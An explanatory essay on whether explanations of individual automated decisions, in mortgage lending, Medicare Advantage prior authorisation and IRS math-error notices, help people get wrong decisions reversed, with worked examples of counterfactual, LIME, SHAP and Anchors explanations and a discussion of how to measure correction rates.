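# Do Explanations of Individual Automated Decisions Help People Challenge Them?

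## What per-decision explanations are and what the law promises

A per-decision explanation gives one person the reasons for one decision about them, unlike a general description of the system, which is the same for everyone. Lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies use software to make such decisions. They also use it to support the people who make them, as Douglas (2025) notes in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*. Many laws require these organisations to explain a decision that goes against someone. A common reason for this duty is that people who know why a decision went against them can challenge it. The question is whether explanations lead organisations to reverse wrong decisions that would otherwise have stood.

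Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use the example of Aisha, a first-time buyer. A bank's automated system turns down her mortgage application because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. Suppose the system would approve her at a ratio of 40 percent or less if the rest of her application stayed the same. The bank's file lists monthly debt payments of $2,150 and a monthly income of $5,000, a ratio of 43 percent. But $400 of those payments is for a car loan that Aisha has already paid off, so her true ratio is 35 percent and she qualifies. The letter gives one reason, a stock phrase from the US government's sample form: "Excessive obligations in relation to income." The phrase matches the bank's file, but Aisha can't tell from it that the bank is still counting the car loan.

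The bank could have explained the same refusal in other forms.

| Form | What Aisha would read |
|---|---|
| Reason code | "Excessive obligations in relation to income." |
| Score with its threshold | "Your score was 612. We approve applications that score 640 or more." |
| Counterfactual explanation | "We would have approved your application if your debt-to-income ratio had been 40 percent or lower." |
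| Feature attribution | "Average applicant: 650. Debt-to-income ratio: −45. Time in current job: −8. Payment history: +15. Your score: 612." |

A reason code is a standard phrase that the lender chooses to state a main reason for its decision. A score and its threshold show how far Aisha fell short, but not why. To produce a counterfactual, a program typically searches for the smallest change to her application that would reverse the result, using a measure of size that the designer chose. It can do this without access to the model's internal workings.

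A feature attribution gives each input a share in the output. One common method, Shapley values, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the score changes when a given input is added. The shares add up exactly to the difference between Aisha's score and the average (650 − 45 − 8 + 15 = 612). Another method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on slightly altered copies of the application and reports the formula's weights.

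None of the four specimens discloses the $2,150.

### Challenge, recourse and justification

Challenging a decision means arguing that it was wrong and that the organisation should reverse it. Recourse means treating the past decision as correct and changing one's own circumstances to get a better one next time. Justification concerns whether the organisation should be using the model at all.

An applicant seeking recourse would take the counterfactual in the table as advice. A 40 percent ratio on $5,000 a month allows payments of $2,000, and the bank's file shows Aisha paying $150 more than that, so she would try to cut her payments by $150. Her real payments are already under the limit, which she can see by doing the division herself, so the same sentence can help her challenge the decision. But she was lucky to get that counterfactual, because many are usually true at once. "We would have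 approved you with a larger deposit" might be just as accurate, and she would have gone away to save. Huang and Grote point out that clerical errors fall more or less at random, so no procedure for choosing counterfactuals can guarantee the one that exposes the mistake. Their much simpler remedy for a case like Aisha's is to show the applicant her record, ask whether it is right, and rerun the application if it isn't. This goes beyond giving her the reason. It is evidence access, the ability to see or test the data, rule or outputs behind a decision.

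Challenge and recourse differ even more when the complaint is discrimination. Recourse requires facts that a person can change, such as savings or debts, while a discrimination challenge depends on facts that she mostly cannot change, such as race or age. "We would have approved you if you were white" gives her no useful advice, but it is very strong evidence. Huang and Grote conclude that nobody should expect a single counterfactual to serve both purposes. Recourse also assumes that the bank and the applicant are cooperating, whereas in a challenge the bank may be better off if she never finds the error.

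Evidence that justifies the system as a whole also does little to help Aisha. A study showing that the bank's model gets 95 percent of cases right would bear on whether the bank should use the model, and it is the bank's job to produce that study. Aisha has to find out for herself whether her case is in the other 5 percent.

Huang and Grote distinguish information that shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review from information that is enough to overturn the decision. In their view, an explanation needs to provide only the first kind to count as supporting a challenge. Aisha's arithmetic would meet that standard. To win, she would probably need a letter from the car lender confirming that she has paid, which no explanation from the bank can supply.

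### Three kinds of error

Aisha's case involves an input error, since the bank had wrong facts about her. A model error is a wrong prediction from correct facts. Huang and Grote give the example of Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and too little iron often leads to fatigue, so the pattern is generally sound. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in his case leaves him with too much iron. A counterfactual explanation ("you would not be at high risk if you were not vegan") includes the premise he needs to dispute, but he can dispute it only if he already knows how diet, iron and his condition are related.

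A rule error is an unlawful or unjustified rule correctly applied. The standard example is the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder about eighteen months before. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, that the tests themselves were discriminatory. If his father was right, checking Behm's answers for mistakes would have been pointless, because the decision could be wrong even if the scoring was flawless.

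### What the law requires

The main legal duties differ in whom they bind and in what they oblige an organisation to disclose.

- The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) obliges US lenders to send an adverse action notice when they refuse credit or worsen its terms. As Collazo (2021) explains in *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the lender must give specific reasons, or tell applicants that they may ask for them, but need not describe how or why a factor counted against them.
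- The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers consumers only but reaches beyond credit, to jobs and insurance for example. Someone who loses out because of a credit report must learn which agency supplied it and that they may obtain a free copy and dispute errors.
- Articles 13 to 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions, both when an organisation obtains their data and when they ask.
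- Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits them by contract or consent, the person may demand human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.
- The due process clauses of the US Constitution bind government bodies, not private lenders. An agency that wants to take away a benefit to which someone is entitled must give adequate notice and a chance to be heard.
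- Article 86 of the EU AI Act provides for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the decision's main elements. It covers harmful decisions that rest on the output of certain high-risk systems, including decisions in which a human has the last word.

Not all of these duties are meant to help people challenge decisions. The legislative history of ECOA's 1976 amendments, which Collazo quotes, gives two purposes for the reasons requirement. Lenders who know they must explain their decisions will discriminate less (deterrence), and rejected applicants will learn where their credit is deficient (recourse). The passage does not mention getting a refusal reversed. Article 22 includes a right to contest decisions, but its list of safeguards does not include an explanation, and some legal scholars have had to argue that the right to contest implies one. The due process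 rule ties explanation to challenge most closely, since the notice is meant to let a person prepare for a hearing.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Philosophers disagree about whether people have a moral right to such explanations. Later writers mostly respond to the argument in *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022). Vredenburgh argues that a right limits what decision-makers may do, so it is justified only if it protects a weighty interest that many people share and that is under threat. It must also protect that interest better than the alternatives would, without imposing too great a burden. She identifies the interest as informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to speak up for themselves when others make the rules, plan their lives around those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. This matters most in institutions that people cannot avoid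 and in which others hold power over them.

Self-advocacy may require only evidence, not an explanation. Kyle Behm never got an explanation, but a tip from a friend was enough for a complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people in his position whose fathers are not lawyers would never have complained, because a layperson told about a "red" score cannot see what is objectionable about it without knowing why the employer thinks the score matters. The reply is plausible, but the two cases differ in the father's profession and neither includes an explanation, so these other applicants may be held back by the lack of a lawyer.

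Vredenburgh partly accepts this, and the right she defends is narrower than its name suggests. Detailed personal explanations would cost institutions too much, and abstract ones would be hard to use without help. She therefore asks for a high-level account of the rules and the reasons for them, together with free experts and advocates. One of her examples is Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme that spread each claimant's yearly income evenly across the year's fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in half the year and nothing in the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights in which they properly claimed benefits. After campaigners publicised the method, she writes, this general description was enough for people to correct mistaken debt notices without learning how the agency had calculated their own. Huang and Grote start from individual counterfactuals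 but also add case workers, and they would let people put a limited number of their own "what if" queries to the model.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that explanations can provide these goods at all. Someone refused a mortgage for lack of loan history may reasonably want to know whether loan history counts because it is a sign of responsible borrowing or because it tracks affluence. Software has no reasons of its own, and the firm behind it often keeps its reasons secret. In complex models, it may be impossible to identify reliably which factors made the difference. Requiring institutions to answer such questions would also subject them to far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced. Taylor would instead judge automated systems by their outcomes, but grants that it is unclear how well this would serve each of the original aims. Karlan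 and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, also object to the special treatment of automated decisions. They hold that in most cases an explanation is superfluous, unobtainable or a second-best way to get what people want from it.

The charge of a double standard fits some laws better than others. Articles 22 and 86 single out automated systems, but ECOA has applied to human loan officers since the 1970s. Vredenburgh's right also extends beyond automated systems, covering any powerful institution that people cannot avoid. Taylor's point still applies to demands for fuller explanations, since American law has never required a lender to say why a factor matters.

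A better defence of explanation is that outcomes and audits concern the system as a whole, and a system that is fine overall can still wrong an individual. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that someone may accept every fact in the file and still dispute the reasoning, in which case access to data and performance figures doesn't help. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, similarly hold that contesting a decision requires knowing its rationale as well as transparency about the system. Access to the file was enough for Aisha but not for Yaojun, because everything in his file is correct. Buijsman concedes that current techniques mostly fail to deliver explanations of this quality, and so wants organisations to arrange their work so that a human can explain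 the final decision without relying on the model.

Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, argue against a general duty to give full explanations. Their argument applies to humans as well as machines, so it involves no double standard. They say that an explanation useful for self-advocacy must be true to the decision and open to independent checking. These requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers must discover the right criteria as they go. A general duty would then make decisions worse, which self-advocacy alone cannot justify. Where people are owed full explanations, Cordasco and Véliz base the duty on legality, fairness and trust. Their argument is strongest for decisions like hiring, and much weaker for a benefit whose conditions are set by statute or a bank that applies a fixed limit to a ratio.

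Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to an explanation. How rare they are is an empirical question, and the answer depends on whether a look at the file, a caseworker or an audit could have caught the error instead.

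## How to measure whether an explanation helped someone challenge a decision

To get her mortgage, Aisha would have to read the bank's letter, work out that the bank is still counting the car loan, ask for a review and win it. The bank would then have to make up for what she had lost in the meantime, for instance by offering her the interest rate she would have got the first time. An explanation helps her challenge the refusal only if it gets her further through these steps than she would have got without it.

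The correction rate is the share of all wrong decisions that end up corrected. For corrections that come about through a challenge, it is the product of five probabilities:

correction rate = P(read) × P(spot | read) × P(file | spot) × P(reverse | file) × P(make good | reverse)

The upright bar means "given", so P(file | spot) is the share who file a challenge among people who have read the notice and spotted the error. The table follows 10,000 wrong denials through the stages, using invented numbers.

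| Stage | Share who get through | People left | Corrections if this share alone rose to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the notice | 80% | 8,000 | 800 |
| Spot the error | 40% | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| File a challenge | 25% | 800 | 2,560 |
| Win a reversal | 80% | 640 | 800 |
| Recover the loss | 100% | 640 | 640 |

The result is 640 corrections, a correction rate of 6.4 percent. If a better explanation doubled the share who spot the error, from 40 to 80 percent, there would be 1,280. Tripling the share who file, from 25 to 75 percent, would give 1,920. Doubling any share doubles the result, so the stages differ only in how far they can rise. Reading can improve by a quarter at most, while filing can quadruple, which gives filing the most room. Even an explanation so clear that every reader spotted the error would leave 8,400 of the 10,000 wrong denials standing. (Filing isn't necessarily the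 best place to spend money, though, since rewording a notice may cost much less than paying for advisers.)

Multiplying the shares is always exact, because each share covers only the people who came through the earlier stages. But it is risky to change one share and assume that the others stay the same. People who spot an error from a vague notice are probably unusually persistent, or have unusually obvious errors. Suppose a clearer notice helps another 3,200 people spot an error, but only 10 percent of them file. That adds 320 challenges and 256 reversals, for a total of 896 corrections instead of the 1,280 expected if the other shares had stayed the same.

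The stages could also reinforce each other. If an explanation names the disputed fact, people know what evidence to send, so more of them might file and more of those who file might win. If spotting doubled, filing rose to 35 percent, and reversals rose to 90 percent, the total would be 2,016. Arithmetic alone can't determine which of these scenarios is closer to the truth.

Some challenges skip the early stages. In American health insurance, someone other than the person who got the letter often files the challenge. The researcher Horný, whose study of insurance denials was reported in Medical Economics (2025), had expected patients to drive the challenges but found that health care providers can drive them instead. A clinic's billing office may recognise a mistake that the patient's letter doesn't reveal. Organisations also find some of their own mistakes without any challenge. An evaluation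 that credits the letter with every correction would therefore overstate the explanation's effect.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Organisations usually know their overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, but seldom know how many of their denials are wrong. The overturn rate is not a reliable measure of error, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those denied. They may have stronger cases than the people who gave up, or just more time and a more determined doctor. Studies of court cases have the same problem, since they include only people who filed.

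Medicare Advantage plans, for example, are private plans that provide Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people and some disabled people. They often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Insurers use artificial intelligence to review some requests, but the published totals don't separate automated decisions from human ones.

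The latest year with both an appeal rate and an overturn rate is 2024. That year, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their providers appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the appealed denials. Insurers therefore fully or partly reversed about 380,000 denials, while more than 3.6 million were never appealed.

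Assume for the moment that every reversal marks a wrong denial and every upheld appeal marks a right one. Call the appeal rate *a* and the overturn rate *o*. Then a share *a × o* of all denials was certainly wrong, and nothing is known about the share *1 − a* that nobody appealed. If all of those were right, the error rate is *a × o*. If all of them were wrong, it is *a × o + (1 − a)*. For 2024:

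- lower bound: 0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093, or 9.3 percent
- upper bound: 0.093 + 0.885 = 0.978, or 97.8 percent

The gap between the bounds is *1 − a*, whatever the overturn rate. If two insurers had the same appeal rate, outsiders would be equally uncertain about their error rates, even if one reversed every appealed denial and the other reversed none. At Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, patients appealed 1.6 percent of denials and won 51 percent of those appeals, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 99.2 percent.

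Comparisons between types of care have the same problem. The Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS) examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. Its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares those figures with the inspectors' results for rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals. The bounds in this table follow from the published rates.

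| Type of care | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |

Overturn rates on appeal don't show what share of all denials were wrong. Insurers could have been wrong in a fifth of their nursing denials and half of their long-term hospital denials, and the overturn rates would still be 95 percent for nursing and 36 percent for long-term hospitals. The HHS Office of Inspector General reasonably took the 95 percent as a sign that insurers had initially refused some patients necessary care, and as a reason to worry about the denials that nobody appealed.

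Even these wide bounds depend on the assumption that a reversal marks an error. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the required documents, so the insurer might have been right to refuse it at the time. A Medicare Advantage insurer also has a reason to avoid upholding its own denial, because the case then goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the plan's public star rating. KFF suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to reverse the denials that are appealed. If some reversals don't mark errors, the true rate could lie below the lower bound, and if insurers wrongly uphold some denials, it could lie above the upper bound.

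More recent data are less useful. For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives an overturn rate of 67 percent in Medicare Advantage. Insurers had to publish the percentage of appeals that succeeded but not the number of appeals, so the bounds can't be calculated. The drop from 80.7 percent doesn't show that anything changed, because the new figure covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers and KFF weighted it by enrolment. A rule the government proposed in 2026 would make insurers publish the counts as well.

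### What a random audit adds

Measuring the error rate requires checking denials that nobody appealed. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this. It drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, and excluded three that were ineligible. Coding experts compared each case with Medicare's coverage rules. Where the question was whether the patient needed the treatment, a doctor read the medical records, and a panel of three doctors had to agree before the treatment counted as necessary.

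An estimated 13.3 percent of the denials (95 percent confidence interval, 8.9 to 19.3 percent), or 1,631 in a single week, were for requests that met Medicare's rules. Insurers reversed about 343 of these wrong denials within three months, a correction rate of about 21 percent.

Every appeal of a wrong denial in the sample succeeded, though the sample was small, so the true success rate may well be below 100 percent. Most of the wrong denials stood because no one appealed them. The audit doesn't show how many patients didn't read the notice, how many didn't spot the error, and how many spotted it but didn't appeal, so we can't infer from it what a better explanation would have achieved.

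Some of the errors would have been hard to spot from any statement of reasons. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. A notice could give that reason in full and the patient still wouldn't learn that Medicare's rules contain no such limit. (The inspectors themselves could not always tell whether the Medicare agency would allow an insurer's extra criteria, so "wrong" here means contrary to Medicare's own coverage rules.)

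The audit also provides a rough check on whether reversals indicate errors. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 86,193 of 1.5 million prior authorisation denials on appeal, or about 6 percent. In the 2019 sample, only 2.8 percent of denials were both wrong and reversed. This is weak evidence for the suggestion that many reversals reflect new paperwork or tactics, because the years and the sets of insurers differ and the confidence interval around the 2.8 percent reaches 5.7 percent.

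A reversal also does not always undo the harm. An 81-year-old with uterine cancer waited five weeks for a CT scan while her provider got a denial overturned, even though the doctors on the panel found that the original request had contained enough information. The insurer would record this as a successful appeal.

### A trial of the notice

An audit can show where the losses occur, but finding out whether an explanation reduces them requires comparing people who got it with similar people who didn't. The most reliable way to do this is to assign notices at random. Of everyone it was about to refuse, a lender or agency would send a random half the usual notice and the other half the same notice with a fuller explanation. Both groups would have the same deadline, appeal form, access to evidence and review process, and the reviewers would not know which notice a person had received. The researchers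 would then compare the two groups' filings, reversals and money or services restored.

Researchers should count challenges and reversals per person refused, including people who never opened the notice. Comparing overturn rates would bring back the selection problem, because those rates cover only people who filed a challenge, and an explanation can change who files. Suppose 10,000 people get each notice. With the usual notice, 1,000 file and 800 win. With the explanation, 1,500 file and 1,050 win. The overturn rate falls from 80 to 70 percent, but 250 more people get their decisions reversed.

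Counting only filings can also mislead, because a good explanation may persuade people whose denials were correct not to file. Filings could then fall while corrections rise. Assigning explanations at random also solves much of the problem of the unknown error rate, because both groups contain about the same number of wrong denials. If the explanation group has 30 percent more corrections, its correction rate is about 30 percent higher. To confirm that reversals are corrections, the researchers could have independent experts check a random sample of cases from each group.

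How many people would such a trial need? Suppose 10 percent of people file after the usual notice and the researchers want to detect a rise to 12 percent. The conventional standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the notices make no difference (the significance level). With *p₁* and *p₂* for the two filing rates, the number in each group is approximately:

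n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Filling in the rates gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,800 people per group. If four in five challenges succeed, the matching rise in reversals is from 8 to 9.6 percent, and detecting it takes about 4,900 people per group. Smaller effects require much larger groups, with a rise in filing from 10 to 11 percent needing about 14,700 people in each.

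These numbers are small for large organisations. Medicare Advantage insurers issue about 11,000 denials a day, enough to fill both groups of the basic trial. They would have to randomise by clinic rather than by patient, because a billing office that saw the fuller notices could apply what it learned to all its patients. The trial would then need more people, because patients of the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes.

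No published trial seems to have randomised the reasons given for real decisions and counted how many decisions were reversed. Field experiments on automated decision systems of any kind are scarce, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes them as "still a nascent effort". Laboratory studies can measure whether people spot an error, but their participants don't risk losing a real benefit or have to file a real appeal.

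*Communicating Employment Supports to Denied Disability Insurance Applicants* (US Office of Evaluation Sciences, 2019) describes the closest example, an experiment by the US Social Security Administration. The agency randomly chose which of about 87,000 people refused disability benefits would get an extra letter within 30 days of the refusal. The letter described job centres and vocational rehabilitation, and the agency then counted appeals. The letter made no detectable difference among people refused at the initial decision or first reconsideration, but it raised appeals by 2.3 percentage points among those refused by an administrative law judge.

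The designers had expected the letter to reduce appeals. OES suggests that it may have reminded people of the refusal and the need to act before the deadline. If so, a letter can increase appeals without explaining anything, and a trial that sent an explanation as an additional letter couldn't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of a reminder. The comparison group would also need a letter, sent on the same day but without the explanation. The experiment measured only whether people appealed, not whether the additional appeals succeeded.

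A recent American tax reform could have provided a much better test. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sends out several million "math error" notices a year, which correct a tax return and demand more tax without the usual formal procedure. People have 60 days to ask the IRS to undo the change. Many of these notices were vague or listed several possible errors without indicating which one applied, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025). A notice must now identify the line of the return and the reason for the change. For example, instead of "There is an error in your Recovery Rebate Credit", it must explain that IRS records show the taxpayer has already received the full credit.

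Congress imposed this requirement in the *Internal Revenue Service Math and Taxpayer Help Act* (2025). President Trump signed it on December 1, 2025, according to the accounting firm RSM, and the new wording is compulsory for notices sent more than twelve months after that. Because the requirement covers all the notices at once, no group still gets the old wording for comparison. Comparing the years before and after wouldn't isolate the effect of the explanations either, because the same notices must now also show the deadline in bold type on the first page and itemise the new calculation. If Congress had let the IRS phase in the explanations in random order, a few weeks of notices would probably have been enough to measure their effect on filing.

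The Act does order a trial of a different feature, the method of delivery. By June 2027 the IRS must send a statistically significant portion of the notices by certified or registered mail and report to Congress how this affected taxpayers' responses and the amounts of tax it cancelled. The trial could show how many responses and how much tax relief are lost because people never receive or open the notice.

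## What explanation methods can show about a wrong decision

Before anyone can test a fuller explanation, someone has to decide what goes into it. Several standard methods can produce one, and a small invented loan shows how differently they handle the same mistake. Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula, in which income and debt are in thousands of dollars:

score = 5 × income − 10 × debt

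The lender approves anyone who scores 100 or more. Rosa earns $42,000 and owes $5,000, so she should score 160. But a clerk swapped two digits and recorded her income as $24,000. Although nothing is wrong with the formula, the incorrect income gives her a score of 5 × 24 − 10 × 5 = 70, and the lender refuses her.

### Four explanations of one refusal

A program that looks for a counterfactual by altering one input at a time finds two answers for Rosa's recorded application. Cutting the debt to 2 gives 120 − 20 = 100, and raising the income to 30 gives 150 − 50 = 100. The lender could therefore truthfully send either of these sentences:

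- "We would have approved you if your debt had been $2,000."
- "We would have approved you if your income had been $30,000."

Rosa earns $42,000, so she can tell at once from the sentence about income that something is wrong. She can't tell this from the sentence about debt, because she does owe $5,000. After reading it, she would probably start paying off the debt.

The explanation she gets depends on whether the lender has the program measure change in dollars or in percentages, and both are reasonable. Her debt would need the smaller change in dollars ($3,000, against $6,000 for her income), but her income would need the smaller change in percentage terms (25 percent, against 60 percent for her debt).

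LIME fits a straight-line formula to the results for slightly altered copies of the application, giving more weight to the closest copies. Because Rosa's lender uses a straight-line formula, LIME recovers that formula, which adds 5 points for each thousand dollars of income and subtracts 10 for each thousand of debt. These weights would be the same if the file listed her income correctly, so she can't detect the error from them. The weights also depend on LIME's settings. If LIME uses only approvals and refusals and alters each figure by at most $1,000, the highest-scoring copy has an income of $25,000 and a debt of $4,000, which scores 85. The lender would refuse every copy, so LIME would give both inputs a weight of zero.

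Shapley values require a comparison with other people. The model can't run with a blank input, so to measure what an input contributed, the method replaces it with values from a reference group. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 36 and a debt of 4, and scores 140. Replacing the average income with Rosa's recorded income changes the score by 5 × (24 − 36) = −60, and replacing the average debt with hers changes it by −10. The formula is so simple that the order of these changes doesn't matter, so −60 and −10 are the Shapley values, and Rosa's score is 140 − 60 − 10 = 70. Rosa might wonder why her income counted against her when her actual income is above average, but only if she knows the average.

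Suppose the lender instead compares Rosa with people it has refused before, whose average income is 20 and average debt 8. They score 20 on average, and Rosa's shares become +20 for income and +30 for debt. Her income now seems to have helped her. Both sets of shares are correct, because each set, added to its own group's average score, gives Rosa's score of 70 (140 − 60 − 10 and 20 + 20 + 30).

Real models have many more inputs, so SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, relies on samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces differences between explanations of the same prediction to this sampling, the choice of reference data and the training of the model. *RelShap* (2026) points out that the default version of SHAP fills in missing inputs without regard to how inputs are related, so its explanation may depend partly on the model's scores for people who are very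 unlikely to exist, such as someone with a student's income and a millionaire's mortgage.

Anchors are rules that were enough to settle the decision. The program takes a condition that the application meets, generates similar applications that also meet it, and counts how often the result stays the same. "Income below 28 and debt of at least 4" always leads to refusal, because the score then stays under 100. That rule would alert Rosa, whose real income is higher. But if the program only tries incomes from 20 up to 28, "debt of at least 4" is enough alone, and a program that prefers short rules will report that instead. Someone with Rosa's real income and debt would get the loan, but the program never tries an income that high.

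All four methods assume the data in the file is correct. If a lender reduces the result to a reason code such as "insufficient income", Rosa doesn't even see the figures. A single printed line, "Income: $24,000", would show her the mistake.

### Who chooses the explanation

Rosa's lender, like Aisha's bank, may prefer that she doesn't find the error. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) called such settings adversarial, unlike cooperative ones such as engineers debugging their own model. They ran four explanation methods on the same prediction about the same person. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of the twelve inputs, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, ranked the ninth input highest. The researchers argued that neither explanation gave the true reason, because a complicated model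 generally has no single reason for a prediction. A lender can therefore choose a convenient explanation without lying.

Developers can also deliberately design a model to produce misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used data on criminal defendants, local crime rates and German borrowers to build models that decided purely by race or gender. They then disguised the models so that LIME and SHAP attributed the decisions to harmless inputs. The disguise worked because both methods rely on the model's outputs for artificial cases.

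More recent research has found that explanations can also change without any intent to mislead. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that routine choices in preparing data can change SHAP's results considerably, and that someone could use such choices to hide the importance of a protected characteristic with little effect on predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used 20 datasets to compare explanations from pairs of models that made the same predictions. In 76.8 percent of the pairs, the models differed on at least one of the three most important inputs, and in 8 percent they shared none of the three. A lender's choice between two such models can therefore change the reasons it gives people without changing its decisions.

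In a study of credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs overall but ranked them differently. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. A lender that reported only the top few factors would either list home ownership first or leave it out, depending on which method it used.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that the methods often calculate different quantities, so some of this disagreement is to be expected. In Rosa's case, LIME's +5 is the effect of another thousand dollars, while SHAP's −60 is a comparison with the average applicant. Disagreement between repeated runs of the same method is harder to excuse. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how much the results of LIME and a sampling version of SHAP vary when only the random numbers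 change, to avoid mistaking this noise for a real effect.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that it is very hard for an auditor to detect whether a lender has cherry-picked its explanations, even with full access to the explanation procedure, because so many counterfactuals are valid and the settings are so flexible. It recommends standard, reproducible procedures instead of trying to detect abuse afterwards.

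That would limit the lender's discretion, but it wouldn't necessarily help Rosa. If a regulator chose the smallest change in dollars, every honest lender would send her the sentence about debt. A more useful standard would require a separate counterfactual for each input. In a model like Rosa's, where more income always helps and more debt always hurts, this would reveal any single wrong entry that caused a refusal, because the threshold must lie between the wrong figure and the right one. It could still miss two small errors that caused the refusal together.

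### Two senses of a wrong decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that explanations like these can't justify reversing a decision. Their argument depends on what it means for a decision to be wrong. Let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Let *p(x)* be the true probability of repayment for people with features *x*, and let τ be the lender's cutoff, say 80 percent. The lender doesn't know the true values of *y*, *x* or *p(x)*. It estimates the probability of repayment from the features it has on record, and approves the applicant if the estimate exceeds τ.

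- A decision is *normatively contestable* if it doesn't match *y*, for instance because the lender refused someone who would have repaid.
- A decision is *epistemically contestable* if it doesn't match what the true features warrant, for instance because the lender refused someone whose true probability *p(x)* is above τ.

If the lender's formula is sound, the decision to refuse Rosa is epistemically contestable. Whether it is also normatively contestable depends on whether she would have repaid, which nobody can know yet. A refusal can also be normatively but not epistemically contestable. For example, a lender that requires an 80 percent chance of repayment is right by its own standard to refuse people with a 60 percent chance, although most of them would have repaid.

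Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker levels. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model makes an epistemically wrong decision about some case close to the person's own. A model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its probability estimate is wrong for some nearby case. They argue that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors can establish only these weaker levels, even when people combine them with sound rules of thumb.

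One of their examples uses real German credit data. A model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more improved the applicant's chances. People this similar should normally get the same decision, so at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but it might be the approval. In a constructed case with a 50 percent cutoff, the model rightly refuses someone with a 20 percent chance of repaying but wrongly approves a similar person whose chance is just over 25 percent. The counterfactual reveals a real error, but correcting it would only mean refusing the other person as well.

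The other methods have the same limit. If LIME shows that an input pushes the estimate in the wrong direction, the estimate must be wrong for some similar case, but it may still be on the right side of the cutoff. If an anchor for refusal conflicts with a good reason for approval, the decision is wrong in some case that fits both, though not necessarily in this person's. The German model was also poor. It was right 68 percent of the time, while approving everybody would have been right about 70 percent of the time. Such blatant contradictions may be less common in models that lenders use.

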